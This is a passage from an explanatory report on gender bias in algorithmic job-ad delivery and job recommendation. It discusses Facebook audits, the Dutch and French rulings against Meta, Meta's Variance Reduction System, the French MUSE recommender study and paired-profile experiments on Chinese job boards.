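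These tests are good evidence that delivery is heavily skewed, since the advertiser targeted nobody by gender and the pattern recurred across countries. They are weaker evidence of the cause, because each figure combines the effects of predicted interest, the prices other advertisers were paying, and any data the software had on people's qualifications. Prices can't be the whole explanation, because if women were expensive to reach, the nursery advert would also have been shown mostly to men. Qualifications could explain more, since most trained mechanics are men and a system that showed the advert only to trained mechanics would also reach mostly men. Nobody asked the women who didn't see the mechanic advert whether they would have wanted the job.

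### Separating interest, price and qualifications

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues had addressed part of this problem in 2019. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes how they advertised jobs such as lumberjack and taxi driver to an audience balanced by gender and race, and found that Facebook's delivery was skewed by both. By running adverts side by side, they ruled out the advertiser's targeting and competition from other advertisers, and concluded that the delivery software caused the skew. They suspected that the software had learned from biased data. For example, if one group responds more to an advert's picture, the software can learn to show that picture mainly to that group.

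In the same year, Lambrecht and Tucker reported that more men than women saw their advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, although its settings were meant to be gender-neutral. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) summarise the reason in *Into the Unknown*. Advertisers compete harder for women, which makes women more expensive to reach, so a system that tries to stretch a budget shows the advert to more men. This explanation does not depend on women being less interested in such careers.

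Neither experiment accounted for qualifications. American employment law allows employers to prefer people with the qualifications a job really requires, so a platform could defend skewed delivery by pointing to differences in qualifications. The 2021 audit by Imana and colleagues tested that defence using pairs of vacancies that required similar skills but came from employers or industries with very different proportions of women. If Facebook considered only qualifications, both adverts in a pair should reach the same mix of women and men, but the mixes should differ if it had learned from who currently does these jobs.

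The two adverts in each pair ran at the same time, to the same audience, on both Facebook and LinkedIn, and the test was repeated with three separate audiences. Because both adverts competed with the same advertisers for the same people, a higher price for reaching women would have affected both. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and included roughly as many women as men. Each advert had a budget of 50 dollars and was set to optimise for conversions.

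| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women | Facebook runs with significant skew | LinkedIn runs with significant skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% in car dealerships generally) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops generally) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

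To decide whether a difference was more than chance, they compared the share of women among the viewers of each advert, $w_A$ and $w_B$, using

$$Z = \frac{|w_A - w_B|}{\sqrt{w(1-w)/n_A + w(1-w)/n_B}}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of views and $w$ is the share of women across both adverts. Anything above 1.96 counts as significant. In one LinkedIn run, women received 233 of the 474 views of the Domino's advert that could be sorted by gender (49%) and 232 of the 426 for Instacart (54%). That gives a $Z$ of about 1.6, so chance could explain it. On Facebook, $Z$ for the sales jobs was 11 or more.

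The LinkedIn result is less reassuring than the table suggests. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from viewers' counties, which LinkedIn withheld for 31 to 43% of views. With samples this small, the researchers could easily have missed a real gap of five percentage points, though the contrast with Facebook is still large.

The Facebook adverts were then rerun with the reach objective, which doesn't ask Facebook to find people likely to act. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each job were still significantly skewed. Asking for conversions therefore probably makes the skew worse, but doesn't create all of it.

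This audit measures a conditional gap, holding qualifications fixed but not preferences. Perhaps more women than men prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza, or have shopped with Instacart and respond to its name. The researchers acknowledge that, without access to users' interests or profiles, they couldn't test a standard such as preference-informed fairness, which allows differences that people themselves prefer. So Facebook can't defend the gap by saying it was only finding qualified people, but it could still say it was finding interested people.

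### The Dutch and French rulings

European law doesn't require a claimant to show how the algorithm works. Luetz (2026), in teaching material on AI and discrimination, cites Directive 2006/54/EC, which covers equal treatment of women and men in employment. The directive defines *indirect discrimination* as an apparently neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the law presumes it, and the respondent must show either that the presumption is mistaken or that the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

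Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann brought the Dutch case against Meta Platforms Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe. Their lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, describe how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights reached its Opinion 2025-17 of 18 February 2025. The Institute first classed the display of job adverts as a service under Dutch equal treatment law, which made Meta responsible as the provider. It accepted that the Global Witness tests established a presumption of indirect discrimination by gender, and found that Meta had not refuted it.

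MediaLaws reports that Meta acknowledged that gender data can be part of the algorithm and did not refute the claim that using such data could promote stereotyping. Bannor told Anadolu Agency that at the hearing Meta listed age, interests, location and gender as data that help determine who sees an advert.

The Institute held that an advertising algorithm can promote stereotyping if nobody checks it, and that Meta therefore has a duty of care to investigate how far this happens and to neutralise it. Meta hadn't shown that it did so. Outsiders can measure who sees a handful of adverts, but only Meta can examine millions of them and find out why they were shown to those people. Under this reasoning, a company can't benefit from a lack of evidence caused by keeping its system's workings secret.

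The claimants had also alleged age discrimination. Global Witness's interest in the subject began in 2019, when it noticed that people aged 55 or over made up only 3% of those who had seen an advert for jobs at Facebook itself, although they made up nearly 20% of Facebook's UK users. Facebook was the employer and may have chosen the audience, so the figure shows little about delivery. The later tests also found that some age groups saw certain adverts more than others did. The Institute still declined to find age discrimination, so a measured difference between groups was not enough by itself for a finding against Meta.

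Meta's main legal argument was that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Publicly, it has relied on its targeting rules. A spokesperson told CNN in 2023, as Dotto reports, that Meta doesn't let advertisers target job adverts by gender and works with outside experts on fairness in algorithms. This doesn't answer the complaint, because Global Witness hadn't targeted by gender. Meta (2023) had itself written, when announcing changes to its American system, that people's interests and activity could affect how adverts reach different groups even without such targeting.

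Global Witness and two women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, brought the French case, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. Tests in France had produced results similar to the Dutch ones. On 10 October 2025, the Défenseur des Droits, France's independent rights watchdog, ruled that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and that this amounts to indirect discrimination. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the decision.

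That wording is a little odd, because treating people differently because of their gender sounds like direct discrimination, which European law permits only in narrow exceptions. If gender is one of the inputs, it is debatable whether the practice looks neutral. By calling the discrimination indirect, both bodies let Meta try to justify the skew, but it persuaded neither of them.

The remedies are weaker than the findings. Dotto reports that the Dutch Institute told Meta to revise its algorithm, but the Institute's opinions don't bind a company as a court judgment does. Reuters reports that the French watchdog also made a recommendation, and gave Meta Ireland and Facebook France three months, a deadline that passed in January 2026. In an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Agency, the lawyer Bannor called the Dutch opinion a precedent, the first time a large technology company had to answer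 in Europe under a national equal treatment law. The agency's report mentioned no court order and no change to how Facebook delivers job adverts.

### The Variance Reduction System

The United States already had a neutralising measure of the kind the Dutch Institute called for. The US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta ended a dispute over housing adverts that had begun with an official complaint in 2018. Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a civil penalty of $115,054, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). The agreement covers only housing adverts, but Meta chose to extend the system to job and credit adverts.

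VRS compares the people who see an advert with the people who could have seen it. The eligible audience consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's settings and has seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. For each group $g$, $E_g$ is the group's share of all the adverts that the eligible audience saw in that time, and $D_g$ is its share of the views of this particular advert. The variance is

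$$\text{Variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|E_g - D_g\right|$$

or roughly the share of views that would have to move from one group to another for the two distributions to match. Meta calculates it separately for gender and for race, using the gender in people's profiles and an estimate of race based on surname and postcode. If women and men each accounted for half of the eligible views and 96% of an advert's views went to men, the variance by gender would be 0.46. The agreed target is a variance of at most 0.10 by gender for 91.7% of housing adverts with 1,000 or more views. For race, the corresponding figure is 81%.

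This is a form of statistical parity. A group that spends more time on Facebook accounts for more of the eligible views, so the target isn't an even split. The target doesn't depend on how interested the groups are in the advert.

To reduce the variance, the system applies a multiplier to the bid. In the earlier example, raising the bid by 30% for women would lift the mechanic's advert from 1.5 to 1.95 cents and let it beat the rival at 1.8. The software that sets the multiplier receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of the variance, but not anyone's gender or race. From these it predicts whether a higher or lower bid would bring the groups closer to their targets.

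In a 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues ran the same adverts with and without VRS. They used adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and switched VRS on by labelling one copy of each as a housing advert. Of the 36 comparisons, 18 concerned race, and in all 18 the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. The gender comparisons were a less demanding test, since the variance in 15 of the 18 was already below 5% without VRS. The researchers also had to estimate the target from the average results of the VRS runs, which tends to make VRS look accurate.

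But with VRS on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same money, and the price of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. Four of the six comparisons for the hair product showed *levelling down*, in which both groups saw less of the advert and the gap closed because the better-served group lost more.

The results for job adverts were worse. When the researchers ran the hair advert without a label, Black users received 60 to 65% of the views. That share fell to 55 to 60% with an employment or credit label, and to 43 to 44% with a housing label. So the voluntary version of VRS did little. The researchers used only one advert for this test, which wasn't for a job, and examined only race, so the results don't show how well VRS handles gender in real recruitment.

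Imana and colleagues also criticise the target. It counts views instead of people, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no variance by gender. It also counts adverts equally, whatever their size. Up to 19% of adverts could miss the target for race, and in a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. The agreement would allow Meta to leave only the largest adverts uncorrected, though the researchers don't show that it did.

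They got better results with the simpler method of splitting the budget equally between groups and running a separate campaign for each. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money. Corpus and Koenecke used a version of budget splitting with an American state agency that advertised help for new businesses on Google. Google's delivery had favoured users it labelled male. Their version also gave a share of the budget to people whose gender Google couldn't infer, and reduced the skew at a lower cost than finer targeting would have.

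Employers can't reserve half of a job advert's budget for women on Facebook, because Meta requires every job advert to be aimed at all genders. The same rule stops employers from excluding women. Only Meta could split the budget by gender, using the data it already holds for its Variance Reduction System (VRS).

In January 2023, when the two sides agreed on the targets, the US Department of Justice announced that court oversight of the settlement would run until 27 June 2026. Unless they extended that period, Meta has had no duty under the settlement to run VRS since then, even for housing adverts, and it was never obliged to run VRS for job adverts. Neither side appears to have announced whether the system is still running.

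### Relevance as a defence

Facebook told Global Witness that it tries to show people adverts they will be interested in. This is a serious argument, because employers pay for views, and a view by somebody who would never apply is mostly wasted. Corpus and Koenecke cite work by Baumann and colleagues showing that if groups really respond at different rates, enforcing parity makes advertising less effective even when every prediction is accurate. Users may also prefer a page without jobs they don't want.

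The argument is strong only when men's and women's interest differs greatly. In the example with click rates of 2% for men and 1.5% for women, 100,000 views by men bring 2,000 clicks, and the same number split evenly between men and women brings 1,750, so the employer loses one click in eight. If only 0.2% of women would click, the even split brings 1,100 clicks, a loss of 45%. The auction can produce nearly the same lopsided audience in both cases, so a figure such as 96% isn't enough to tell whether the difference in interest is large or small. It may exaggerate that difference, as the film lists exaggerated women's tastes.

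Some differences in who sees a job advert have nothing to do with relevance. Some women missed Lambrecht and Tucker's advert because other companies would pay more for their attention. An employer may have a sound commercial reason to buy the cheaper views, but Facebook can't present the resulting skew as a service to those women.

A prediction that is right about women in general can also be wrong about a particular woman. Suppose a woman reads about engines every evening. If the software relies on her reading, it will probably show her the mechanic's job. If it also lowers its estimate because she is a woman, she may miss an advert that a man with the same reading habits gets. Meta's statements at the Dutch hearing don't rule this out. Comparing delivery to women and men who have shown the same interest in a kind of work would settle the matter, but Meta hasn't published that comparison.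 A job board could make this comparison more easily because its users state what they are looking for.

Even accurate predictions only tell Facebook who is likely to click. Bannor objects that a profile built to find likely clickers doesn't show whether somebody is suited to or qualified for a job. It also doesn't show what the person would want after reading the advert. People who never see a vacancy can't correct the prediction by applying.

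Under the legal test, it also matters whether the skew is necessary. Showing people relevant adverts is a legitimate aim, and any reasonable correction that still took interest into account would leave some difference between the audiences for mechanic and nursery nurse jobs. But VRS cut large variances in housing-labelled adverts while reducing their reach by about a tenth, and budget splitting did better. Since these alternatives sacrifice so little reach, relevance doesn't justify leaving delivery uncorrected. It could justify stopping short of full parity if Meta showed how much of the skew follows from what individual users want. Meta could also absorb part of the loss in reach, which currently falls on employers who did not choose the skew.

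Imana and colleagues suggest letting users switch off relevance ranking for jobs, housing and credit while keeping it for everything else. This would suit people who want to see jobs unlike those they are usually shown, and nobody else's adverts would have to change. On its own it would help few people, because a woman who has never seen the mechanic's advert has little reason to look for the setting.

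## Job recommendations in France and China

The French public employment service asks people which occupation they want, whereas Facebook has to guess whether somebody wants a mechanic's job. People who register with the service also state the lowest wage they would accept, how far they would travel and how many hours they would work, and the service records their qualifications. Researchers can then check whether software shows different jobs to women and men who have asked for the same thing.

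In *Fairness in job recommendations* (2023), Bied, Gaillac and colleagues made this comparison for MUSE, a recommender they had developed with the service. The service wasn't using MUSE to advise anyone, so the audit measures what the software would have recommended.

### A recommender trained on past hires

The researchers trained MUSE on hires in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region between 2019 and mid-2022. The data cover 1.2 million job seekers, 2.2 million adverts and about 286,000 hires, some of which were held out for testing. For each job seeker, MUSE picks 1,000 adverts and ranks them by how closely each pairing of person and job resembles past hires. Its inputs include the person's wishes, skills, CV text, past unemployment and number of children, but not gender. The researchers did know each person's gender, so they could compare the results for women and men.

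They trained the software on hires because a hire shows that both the job seeker and the recruiter were interested. But hiring records can also reflect recruiters' prejudices. If recruiters in some trade turn women away, the records will include few women hired there, and the software may learn to rank those jobs low for anyone whose CV resembles a typical woman's.

By the standard of equal accuracy, women did slightly better than men. Among people who found a job, that job was in the software's top 20 recommendations for 36.6% of women and 33.3% of men, a measure called recall at 20. Bied and colleagues suggest that women's choices are easier to predict because women put more weight on a short commute.

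### Splitting the gap

Let $Y$ be some feature of the job at the top of a person's list, such as its weekly hours, and let $G$ be 1 for women and 0 for men. The raw gap is the difference between the averages:

$$\delta = E[Y \mid G=1] - E[Y \mid G=0]$$

The conditional gap, $\tau$, compares women and men who have the same search wishes and qualifications, written $Z$:

$$Y = \mu_0(Z) + \tau G + \varepsilon$$

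Here $\mu_0(Z)$ is what men with those wishes and qualifications get on average, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. If each wish simply adds to or subtracts from the outcome, the raw gap splits into two parts:

$$\delta = \underbrace{\gamma_0^{\top}\big(\bar{Z}_{w} - \bar{Z}_{m}\big)}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{(\gamma_1 - \gamma_0)^{\top}\bar{Z}_{w}}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

where $\bar{Z}_w$ and $\bar{Z}_m$ are the average wishes and qualifications of women and men, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_0$ are the weights that these carry in women's and men's recommendations.

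In a hypothetical example, 10% of men and 30% of women want part-time work. The software recommends 38-hour jobs to men who want full-time work and 24-hour jobs to men who want part-time work, so men's recommendations average 36.6 hours. If women got the same recommendations as men with the same preference, theirs would average 33.8 hours. Suppose instead that women's recommendations are 0.4 hours shorter than those of men with the same preference, so they average 33.4. The difference in preferences then explains 2.8 hours of the 3.2-hour gap and leaves 0.4 unexplained.

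Real job seekers state so many wishes that exact matches are rare. Bied and colleagues therefore used double machine learning, which replaces matching with two predictions. One model predicts the feature of the recommended job from $Z$, and another predicts from $Z$ how likely the person is to be a woman. Subtracting both predictions from the actual values gives

$$Y - m(Z) = \tau\,(G - p(Z)) + \varepsilon$$

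where $m(Z)$ is the predicted feature and $p(Z)$ the predicted probability of being a woman. What remains on each side is whatever wishes and qualifications failed to predict, and $\tau$ measures how closely the two remainders move together.

The method doesn't work well for people whose wishes and qualifications strongly predict their gender, because there is hardly anyone of the other gender to compare them with. A model predicted gender correctly about 88% of the time, and the researchers kept only the people it gave a 5% to 95% probability of being a woman. This *overlap sample* contained about two-thirds (234,145) of the 358,682 people registered in a randomly chosen week of 2022.

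The table shows how women's top recommendations differed from men's. A male-dominated occupation is one where women make up less than 20% of job seekers.

| Women compared with men | Everyone, raw | Overlap sample, raw | Overlap sample, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −2.3% | −1.6% | −0.4% |
| Weekly hours | −2.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Job in a male-dominated occupation | −41 points | −22 points | −3.3 points |
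| Permanent contract | −4.0 points | −3.4 points | −1.4 points |
| Distance from home | −0.5 km | −0.2 km | +0.4 km |

Bied and colleagues report that wishes and qualifications leave 17% of the pay gap unexplained. They divide the conditional gap of 0.4% by the raw gap of 2.3% in the full population, which includes people for whom they could not estimate a conditional gap. In the overlap sample, which excludes those people, the raw gap is 1.6%, so the unexplained share is about 25%. The corresponding shares are about 19% for hours and 15% for male-dominated occupations.

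These shares also depend on the prediction method. The table uses random forests, which average many decision trees. When the researchers switched to XGBoost, another tree-based method, the conditional gaps grew to 1.0% for pay, 1.0 hours a week and 11 points for male-dominated occupations, leaving at least half of each raw gap in the overlap sample unexplained. The gaps kept the same direction but changed noticeably in size, although Bied and colleagues describe the results as not sensitive to the choice of method. The estimates may differ because a model that captures less of the influence of people's wishes makes more of the gap look unexplained.

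The recommended jobs also met slightly fewer of women's own criteria than of comparable men's, which should concern even those who think a recommender should simply follow preferences. The researchers checked each job against the person's criteria for distance, occupation, wage, contract and hours, and calculated the share of the five that it met. This share was 0.011 lower for women than for comparable men, or about one more unmet criterion for every 18 women. The difference is small, but more than half of the raw gap remained after the controls.

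### Which wishes should count?

To estimate a conditional gap, researchers have to decide which differences between women and men count as explanations. Bied and colleagues controlled for the lowest acceptable wage, the target occupation and contract, the maximum commute and the desired hours. They also controlled for qualifications such as years of experience, skills, training, driving licences and languages. They did not control for the number of children, past unemployment or the text of the CV, although the software used all three.

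Some of these controls may hide unfair treatment. A woman might say she would accept a low wage because she expects employers to offer her little, or ask for part-time work because she can't find childcare. These may be adaptive preferences, formed in response to restricted options, yet the method counts their effect on her recommendations as explained. Bied and colleagues accept that a policymaker could consider such differences unfair and impose parity. Controlling for years of experience raises a similar problem if past discrimination kept women out of work.

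A mother who has to collect a child at four o'clock still can't take a job that finishes at six, no matter why she is the one who collects the child. The software should therefore consider the hours she says she can work when it chooses which jobs to show her, even if the government regards the resulting gap between women and men as a reason to provide more childcare.

The lowest wage a job seeker will accept is different, because it only determines which jobs she would refuse. Someone who would accept 12 euros an hour presumably still prefers 14. If software shows her worse-paid jobs because her minimum is low, it treats the minimum as a target, and controlling for that minimum makes the mistake look like respect for her wishes. A low minimum may also indicate that she can expect only modest offers, but the software can judge that from her qualifications.

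The conditional gap can also overstate discrimination, because CVs describe experience that the service's standard fields miss. If women and men with the same entries in those fields have done different work, some of the unexplained gap may reflect real differences in qualifications. The conditional gap is therefore not a reliable measure of discrimination, or a reliable lower limit on it.

Dropping a third of job seekers also narrowed the gap. In male-dominated occupations, the raw gap fell from 41 to 22 points before the researchers controlled for anything, because the people with the most gender-typical profiles were gone. The conditional gap describes only those who remained, so it can't show whether, or how much, the software steers the others by gender.

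Controls can reveal a gap as well as shrink one. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency, where analysts use a search platform to draw up shortlists for employers. Overall, women and men were shortlisted at about the same rate, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's rate was only 79% of men's. Women must therefore have done better in other jobs or sought vacancies where a larger share of candidates was shortlisted. Because people partly chose the shortlists and the data lacked candidates' qualifications, the audit provides little evidence about recommendation software. But it shows that an agency can pass a test of overall parity while women are shortlisted less often in one part of the market.

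### Comparison with hires and applications

Bied and colleagues also compared MUSE's recommendations with the jobs that people in the overlap sample had found. For a smaller group of these people, they could also trace applications and compare the recommendations with those. All the gaps below are conditional on wishes and qualifications.

| Women compared with men | Actual hires | MUSE, same people | Actual applications | MUSE, same people |
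|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −1.0% | −0.5% | −1.2% | −1.1% |
| Weekly hours | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Job in a male-dominated occupation | −14 points | −6 points | −14 points | −7 points |
| Distance from home | −1.7 km | +0.5 km | −4.3 km | +0.5 km |

The software narrowed the gaps in hours and occupation and did not widen the gap in pay, where the differences are small enough to be due to chance. This is good evidence that MUSE wouldn't have made its users' choices more stereotyped, at least in its first round of recommendations.

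Women applied for jobs 4.3 kilometres closer to home than comparable men did, but MUSE recommended them jobs half a kilometre further away than those it recommended to the men. If women care more about a short commute, MUSE served them worse by not reproducing this difference. By statistical parity, however, its recommendations were better than the job seekers' own applications, because the gap between women and men was smaller.

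A gap no larger than the one in applications is acceptable only if applications show what people want. Bied and colleagues explain why they may not. In their model, a person applies when

$$\tilde{\pi}\,(U - U_0) \geq k$$

where $U$ is the value of having the job, $U_0$ the value of staying as they are, $k$ the cost of applying, and $\tilde{\pi}$ the person's own estimate of the chance of getting it. (The full model adds a random element to $U$.) Suppose a job would be worth 100 more than unemployment to a woman and to a man, and an application costs each of them 10. If he thinks he has a 20% chance, applying is worth 20 to him and he applies. If she expects recruiters to favour men and puts her chance at 5%, it is worth 5 and she doesn't. The records would show a man who wanted the job and a woman who didn't, although they wanted it equally.

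### Making the software blind to gender

Since MUSE never received gender, deleting a gender field was not an option. The researchers instead used *adversarial de-biasing*. As in the counterfactual model tested on film data, a second network, the adversary, tries to predict gender from the recommender's internal descriptions, and the recommender learns to make it fail while still predicting hires:

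$$\min\; L_{\text{hire}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{gender}}$$

$L_{\text{hire}}$ is the recommender's error in predicting hires, $L_{\text{gender}}$ is the adversary's error in predicting gender, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the adversary's error. Training alternates between updating the two networks.

| | No de-biasing | $\lambda = 0.001$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 20, everyone | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.335 |
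| Recall at 20, women | 0.366 | 0.360 | 0.348 |
| Recall at 20, men | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0.320 |
| Pay gap, raw | −1.2% | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| Hours gap, raw | −1.9 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Male-dominated occupations, raw | −24 points | −4.5 points | −4.7 points |
| Male-dominated occupations, conditional | −5.8 points | −0.9 points | −1.2 points |

At the heaviest setting, the top 20 recommendations would have included the right job for 335 out of 1,000 people who found one, down from 351. That figure fell by 18 per 1,000 for women and 13 for men, but remained higher for women. Bied and colleagues present this as a trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment.

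The table suggests that the trade-off can be mild. The lightest setting achieved almost all the reduction in the gaps with less than a third of the loss in recall. Increasing $\lambda$ a thousandfold narrowed the gaps only slightly more and caused further losses. It isn't clear why the lightest setting worked so well, since the adversary could still identify gender 85% of the time, compared with 53%, close to guessing, at the heaviest setting. An operator may be able to narrow the gaps without removing all information about gender.

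Recall is an imperfect measure of how much worse the recommendations become, because it is calculated as if the job somebody took was the right one to recommend. If a woman took a poorly paid job because she didn't know of a better one, a list without that job isn't necessarily worse for her.

But the method penalises any information that reveals gender, including a wish for part-time work, so it pushes towards statistical parity even where men and women want different things. Bied and colleagues leave for later work a version that targets only the unexplained gap. They also warn that if job seekers dismiss the altered recommendations as irrelevant, everyone gets a worse list and inequality doesn't change. Only trials with real job seekers could show whether this would happen.

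### Jobs people want and jobs they can get

In 2022 and 2023, some of the same researchers did test recommendations on job seekers, although they didn't test de-biasing. For *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026), Bied, Caillou and colleagues emailed people registered with the French service in the same region. About 50,000 agreed to take part, and each received ten recommendations from a randomly assigned algorithm. One algorithm matched vacancies to people's stated wishes and qualifications. Another predicted hires, much as MUSE did, but its inputs included sex.

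The two approaches ranked jobs very differently. On average, the vacancy that ranked first on predicted hiring came 2,027th on stated criteria. In the 2022 trial, people gave the lowest ratings to lists based on stated criteria alone and the highest to lists that mixed the two approaches. In 2023, an algorithm trained to predict applications drew about twice as many applications as the one based on stated criteria. Registration forms evidently leave out some of what people want. This makes the fit score in the earlier audit less reliable, and gives less reason to assume that the audit's controls capture people's preferences.

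Bied and colleagues (2026) argue that a recommender shouldn't just imitate applications either. An application reveals that somebody thought it worth the trouble, but not how much they stood to gain. In their model, the value of showing a person a vacancy is proportional to

$$p \times \big[-\log(1 - p_a)\big]$$

where $p_a$ is the probability that the person applies and $p$ the probability of being hired after applying. If someone is equally likely to apply for two jobs but has a 10% chance of getting one and a 2% chance of getting the other, the better prospect is worth five times as much.

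This is sensible advice for an individual and saves people from wasting applications, but it becomes troubling when $p$ depends on prejudice. Suppose a woman and a man are equally likely to apply for a warehouse job, and the recruiter hires 10% of the men who apply but only 2% of equally able women. The job is then worth a fifth as much to her under the formula, so it ranks lower on her list. The software would pass on the recruiter's discrimination while serving her interests. Bied and colleagues set wider social aims aside, leave fairness to future work, and don't report the trials' results by gender.

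### Identical profiles on Chinese job boards

No matter how many controls researchers add, real women and men may still differ in ways that weren't measured. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, avoided this problem by inventing the job seekers. They created 2,240 profiles on China's four largest job boards, in pairs that differed only in the declared gender and a name to match. Both members of a pair had the same education, experience and current job, and looked for work in the same occupation, industry and city. The profiles covered 35 types of job on each board, some mostly done by women, some mostly by men and some mixed.

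This directly tests counterfactual fairness in its narrow form, in which only the person's gender changes. Of the adverts recommended to one member of a pair, 87.6% were also recommended to the other, and the remaining 12.4% differed systematically. Averaged over all recommendations, the jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less, asked for 0.9% less experience and were 1% less likely to come from a firm with more than 1,000 employees than those recommended to men.

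The adverts differed more in wording than in pay. Zhang and Kuhn checked whether the 172 most common words and phrases in the adverts were stereotypically female or male, using four sources: word lists from earlier studies, a survey on an American platform, a survey on a Chinese platform, and ChatGPT. A word's score was the number of sources that linked it to a gender, and an advert's score was the total for its words. Adverts shown only to the woman were more likely to mention patience, carefulness, maternity leave, flexible schedules, and the applicant's face and figure. Those shown only to the man were more likely to mention leadership, work under pressure, night work and long trips.

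Over all recommendations, women's adverts contained 0.072 standard deviations more stereotypically female wording. In an earlier version of the study, Zhang and Kuhn (2024) had put the gap at 0.58 standard deviations, eight times as much. The data hadn't changed. The earlier figure compares only the adverts that one member of a pair saw and the other didn't. Shared adverts contribute no difference, so including them shrinks the gap in proportion:

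$$\text{gap over all adverts} = \text{share not in common} \times \text{gap among those adverts}$$

or about $0.124 \times 0.58 = 0.072$. The pay gap shrinks from 1.54% to 0.2% in the same way.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The larger one describes only the cases where the boards' choices for women and men differ, and it leaves little doubt that those choices follow stereotypes. The smaller one is the right measure of how much a woman's search differs from a man's, and it suggests that the difference is slight. The older abstract gives only the larger figure, so readers could easily think that the boards showed women and men largely different work.

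The profiles in the Chinese experiment asked for the same narrow type of job, which left the job boards little room to steer a woman from, say, engineering into administration. The results therefore don't show that job boards treat women and men almost alike in general. Real women and men often ask for different jobs and build up different histories on a site. The raw gaps in France include the effect of these differences, which the Chinese experiment was designed to exclude.

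### How the boards produced the gap

The experiment ran in rounds so that each new source of information reached the boards at a known time. In round 0, the researchers published both profiles in a pair at the same moment and collected the recommendations immediately. Neither account had yet been used to click on anything, and no recruiter had seen either profile, so the boards could use only what the profiles contained.

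The gaps in experience, firm size and wording were already there, and were about as large as in the whole experiment. The two profiles differed only in gender and name, so the boards must have been using gender. Zhang and Kuhn think the boards were much more likely to have used the declared gender than the name. Chinese rules did not forbid this. Boards sometimes spread vacancies among similar users to avoid a rush on one employer, so a difference between two lists wouldn't by itself have proved that they used gender. But that practice wouldn't consistently send the adverts mentioning patience to women.

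Two weeks later, recruiters had had time to find the profiles, which still hadn't been used to apply for any jobs. The share of adverts that a pair did not have in common had risen from 9.7% to 12.2%, and was now higher for pairs that recruiters had viewed more often. This suggests that the boards take account of recruiters' interest, but it isn't conclusive, because this share and the number of views could both be higher in occupations with many vacancies.

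From then on, each profile applied to its top ten recommended jobs every two weeks, and the researchers collected a new list immediately after each batch. The gap in stereotypically female wording grew from 0.07 to 0.10 standard deviations over this period. Zhang and Kuhn take this as a sign that the boards also learn from applications. The evidence is weak, because recruiters were reacting throughout, and the gap didn't grow significantly in the few seconds between an application and the next list, when only the application could have affected it.

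So most of the measured gap would probably disappear if the boards stopped using gender to match new profiles with adverts. Zhang and Kuhn point out that this might have a drawback. None of their profiles mentioned flexible hours, night work or travel, so the boards in effect used gender to guess people's preferences. The guess helps a woman with typical preferences find suitable jobs faster, but it hinders a woman who would happily travel. They suggest that boards ask people about such preferences. For hours and travel, this would serve both women better than guessing, though it would make the form slightly longer. Asking would not justify showing women more adverts that mention their looks, which is hard to defend as a service to anybody looking for work.

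### When employers' gender requests disappeared

Many Chinese job adverts used to state whether the employer wanted a man or a woman. On 1 March 2019, a job board in the city of Xiamen removed these requests from all its adverts overnight, on official orders and without warning. Kuhn and Shen (2023) studied the effects in *What Happens When Employers Can No Longer Discriminate in Job Ads?* The board had no significant recommendation algorithm and people searched by keyword and menu, so the removal changed only the information in the adverts.

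Kuhn and Shen (2021), the working paper that preceded the published article, gives the shares before and after the change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women among applicants for jobs that had asked for men | 5.6% | 10.5% |
| Women among those whom employers contacted for these jobs | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Men among applicants for jobs that had asked for women | 10.0% | 26.0% |
| Men among those whom employers contacted for these jobs | 6.8% | 19.4% |

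Adverts that had never stated a preference showed almost no change, and nothing similar happened at the same point in 2018, so removing the stated preferences very probably caused the shift. According to the published article, women's share of the people contacted for "men's" jobs rose by 61%, and men's share for "women's" jobs rose by 146%, after adjusting for the age and mix of the adverts.

Women's share of applications for "men's" jobs nearly doubled overnight, which is too fast for a change in tastes. In the French model's terms, $\tilde{\pi}$ changed, which is people's estimate of their chances. Some women had evidently been willing to do these jobs all along but were put off by the adverts. A recommender trained on the earlier applications would have predicted that women weren't interested, and checking its recommendations against those applications would not have revealed the mistake.

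Employers were also more flexible than their adverts suggested. Before the change, women who applied despite a request for men heard back at 87% of the men's rate. Afterwards, their relative rate fell to 73% as more women applied, but employers were still willing to consider them. Kuhn and Shen infer that many of the requests expressed weak preferences or outdated stereotypes.

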